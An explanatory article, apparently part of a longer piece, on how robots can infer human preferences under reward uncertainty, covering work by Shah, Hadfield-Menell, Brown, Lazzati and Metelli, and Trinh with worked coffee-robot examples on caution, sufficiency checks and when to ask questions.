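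Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated rooms, where the robot's instructions always left something out. They compared it with two simpler kinds of caution, which penalise the robot for changing anything or for changes it can't undo. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted:

| What Alice wanted | Instructions only | Avoid all change | Avoid irreversible change | Infer wishes from the room |
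|---|---|---|---|---|
| don't break the vase in the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| don't break the moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| pick apples | no | no | no | yes |
| keep the train running on fresh batteries | no | no | no | yes |
| don't break a vase far from Alice's usual route | no | yes | yes | no |

The robot that avoided all change broke the train, because that kept the train in the same place. Only the robot that inferred wishes picked apples, because it saw two apples in a basket and concluded that someone had put them there. But the same robot broke the vase in the last test. Alice would never have passed that vase, whatever she wanted, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it.

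### How the room came to be so

The inference depends heavily on how many past trips the robot assumes. If the laptop owner bought the machine last week and has made only ten trips since, seeing it clean should raise the robot's probability that the owner cares, but only to 0.55. A robot that assumes 200 trips will still put the probability at 0.98.

When Shah and colleagues had the robot assume that Alice had been acting for too short a time, it learned little. When it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid, but it inferred that Alice hardly cared about apples, since she had picked only two in all that time. Not knowing where Alice had started helped, because the robot then considered that she might have come from the other door, past the distant vase, and it left that vase alone.

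The robot also knew exactly how each room worked and which features might matter, an assumption the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. A later paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), relaxed this assumption by training networks to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. It reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

A more basic objection is that the state of a room also reflects what people failed to do. In their blog post about the vase experiments, *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out that the reward inferred from Alice's messy room gives the robot no reason to clean, even if she has just asked it to. Their robot adds the inferred reward to the instructed one, using a constant the researchers tuned to balance the two. They say it would be better to ask Alice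 when the two conflict.

Research on tidying robots has since turned to how people actually arrange objects. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people each arrange six sets of household objects on a screen, in scenes such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. Methods that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the objects already in place did better than methods that used only one. People's arrangements were also less consistent than the written rules in earlier datasets, and people might put the same jar on different shelves.

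Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, add that earlier methods usually assume everything already in the room is in the right place, when someone may just have left a mug on the worktop. Their robot can leave an object unplaced, and it consults a language model only when it is unsure. It beat earlier methods based on language models, but a language model also generated the homes and habits in their new test, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would handle real mess. An object's place can also fail to show why the object matters, since a cherished mug may share a shelf with a spare one. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists ownership and emotional value among the things a household robot should know.

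### Treating instructions as evidence

Engineers overlook things too, when they write a reward function by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the scenes she had in mind:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × average reward under w of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those scenes)

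Suppose an engineer tests a coffee robot on desks without papers and gives papers a weight of zero. Any other weight would have produced the same behaviour on those desks, so the zero is no evidence that papers don't matter, and the robot's prior belief about papers stays unchanged.

The researchers tested this on a grid with grass, dirt and a target. The designer's reward favoured dirt over grass and left out lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that followed the reward as written drove through lava when that was the shortest way. A robot that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them avoided it. The method worked even when the robot had no feature for lava and received each square as 50 numbers. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrains, because some lava then looked like the target.

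### The best path on average and the cautious path

Knowing that several rewards are possible helps only if it changes the robot's plan. A Bayesian robot usually chooses the path with the highest average reward, but that path can still have a small chance of leading to something the person would hate.

Suppose the near path past the laptop delivers the coffee a little sooner. The robot puts the chance that the laptop matters at 5%, and if it does matter, passing it subtracts 10 points. Leaving the cup where it is scores 0.

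| Plan | Laptop doesn't matter (95%) | Laptop matters (5%) | Average | Average of the worst tenth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near path | 3 | −7 | 2.5 | −2 | −7 |
| far path | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| leave the cup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The near path is best on average, and the far path is best in the worst case. The fifth column shows a compromise, conditional value at risk, which averages the outcomes over the least favourable tenth of the robot's beliefs. For the near path, half of that tenth scores −7 and the other half scores 3.

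Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this measure with the average:

score = λ × average + (1 − λ) × average of the worst tenth

With λ = 1 the robot considers only the average, and with λ = 0 only the worst tenth. On this desk, it takes the near path only if λ is above 0.89. The right setting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Brown and colleagues suggest that a car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, while a robot vacuum cleaner can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern.

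They tried the method on a small grid of white and red squares, after a single demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration showed that red was worse but not by how much, and it didn't cover the corner where a shortcut ran across red squares. A robot that planned for the average took the shortcut. A cautious robot that judged its own total reward also took it, because the longer route over white might earn little reward too, but it crossed only one red square. A cautious robot that compared itself with the demonstrator avoided red, since the demonstrator had never touched it. How a cautious robot behaves therefore depends on whether it compares itself with the demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to problems too large to solve exactly, and reports clear gains over other imitation methods when demonstrations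 leave the reward ambiguous.

### When caution stops the robot

Suppose there are also papers beside the far path, with a 5% chance that passing them also loses the robot 10 points. The average for the worst tenth of outcomes on the far path drops to −3, and its worst case is −8. Leaving the cup is now the best plan by both cautious measures, so the robot brings no coffee. Yet if the two wishes are independent, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that the person objects to both routes.

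Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this behaviour to the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't change which plan is best under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives a plan its lowest score. If leaving the cup scores zero under every candidate, the robot moves only when it finds a plan that beats doing nothing under all of them. They got better results by setting the zero at the average behaviour in the training scenes, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. This assumes that the robot can still do something familiar.

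Caution has drawbacks even when the robot does move. Brown and colleagues warn that a cautious self-driving car could never merge onto a busy motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava.

### Caution without probabilities

The weighted score needs a probability for each reward, which the robot doesn't have if it has only the set of rewards that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case method works without probabilities, and it also gives the largest loss its choice could cause.

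Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated Alice who likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers driving on the right of a road to driving on the left, given where the objects are. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards consistent with that feedback put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm outputs the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an algorithm that picked any consistent reward could be wrong by 1.64. The true value is 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which side Alice prefers. They conclude that when the possible loss is too large, the algorithm should collect more feedback if it can.

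Later that year, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argued for a less cautious choice in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They note that planning for the worst case can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. It also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because the loss could otherwise grow without bound, and it isn't clear how the choice of limit affects the result. They recommend planning for the average of a bounded part of the set instead. They also show that giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits makes some behaviours more likely than others before anyone has demonstrated anything. On the desk without papers, equal weight on the two rewards in the table would give the near path an average of −2, so even a robot that planned for the average would go the far way round.

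### Has the robot seen enough?

Instead of acting cautiously for ever, a robot can check whether it needs more demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the check on regret, scaled by how much a random plan would lose:

regret = (best possible reward − reward of the robot's plan) / (best possible reward − reward of acting at random)

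A regret of 0 means the plan is as good as possible, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it draws many candidate rewards from its beliefs and computes the plan's regret under each. It then finds a value that, say, 95% of the results fall below, with an allowance for the limited number of samples. If this value is under the threshold the person has set, the robot announces that it has seen enough demonstrations.

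In simulated grids, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and was nearly always correct. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 bound would have required about 180,000 demonstrations to guarantee a regret of 0.3.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots through a website, with the threshold at 0.3. In a grid task, the method needed demonstrations in 22% of the states before it stopped. A robot that stopped when its plan no longer changed needed 45%, and one that tested itself on held-out demonstrations needed 64%. In a driving task, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. People rated the resulting behaviour at least as highly, though the differences weren't significant. In simulation, the robot needed a further 13% fewer states when it could request a demonstration where its possible regret was highest.

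The check limits how often a large loss can happen, but not how large it can be. If the robot's beliefs put the probability that the laptop matters at 4%, the near path has a 96% chance of no regret and passes a 95% test. If the laptop does matter, the near path scores 9 points less than the far path. This is partly why Brown and colleagues preferred to average over the worst outcomes.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

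The bound covers only the rewards the robot considers possible. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the teacher share the same features, so a robot without a feature for papers may report almost no regret while carrying coffee over them.

A wrong model of the teacher can do the same damage even when the features are right. In the original two-path example, the robot assumes an attentive teacher, so ten demonstrations along each path reduce the probability that the laptop matters to 0.0002. The near path then easily passes the sufficiency test, and it also passes the cautious test because the worst tenth of its outcomes now averages 2.98. If the teacher cares about the laptop but was watching the cup, the robot will take the worst available path with high confidence.

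In simulations by Trinh and colleagues, the check stayed over 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. This result is less reassuring about a distracted teacher, whose mistakes all concern the same feature, than about a teacher who makes scattered mistakes. Other guarantees have similar conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward, and Kim and colleagues must assume that their limits on the teachers' errors don't exclude the true reward.

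If the robot also allows for an inattentive teacher, as in the three-hypothesis version of the example, the probability that the laptop matters is about one half after the same twenty demonstrations. The near path then correctly fails the test, and the robot has to ask.

### When a question is worth asking

Several of these papers end up recommending questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up queries to be the key to using an uncertain reward well, and the advice from Lazzati and Metelli to collect more feedback amounts to the same thing. This suggests a simple rule, that the robot should ask when the answer could improve its choice of action by more than the question costs:

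(average score of the best plan after hearing the answer) − (score of the best plan now) > cost of asking

On the desk without papers, the near path has the best average score, 2.5. If the robot asks whether the laptop matters and the person answers truthfully, the robot can take the near path in 95% of cases and the far path in the other 5%, for an average of 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.95. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.45 points, or by 0.31 if people answer correctly only 90% of the time. The robot should ask if interrupting the person lowers the score by less than this gain.

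This rule and information gain can pick different questions. Suppose the robot knows that the laptop matters but not whether the penalty for passing it is 10 points or 20, and the two are equally likely. A truthful answer about the size of the penalty would provide one bit of information, compared with 0.29 bits for an answer about whether the laptop matters at all. But the robot would take the far path either way, so knowing the size of the penalty has no value for this task.

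A question is worth most when the robot would otherwise do nothing. With papers beside the far path, the cautious robot leaves the cup where it is and scores 0. If it asks about the laptop, 95% of the time it learns that the near path is fine and earns 3 points, so the question is worth 2.85 points on average. A question about an apple that no route goes near is worth nothing, even if the robot knows very little about apples.

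The rule relies on the same beliefs as the methods it draws on. When the robot puts the probability that the laptop matters at 0.0002, the question is worth less than 0.002 points and the robot doesn't ask. An engineer could keep the probability of a common wish at 0.05 or higher until the person confirms that they don't have it, which would restore the question's value to 0.45. But if the engineer set this minimum for twenty objects beside the shortest route, the robot might ask twenty questions before moving the cup, so the engineer would have to choose which wishes are common or serious enough to need one.
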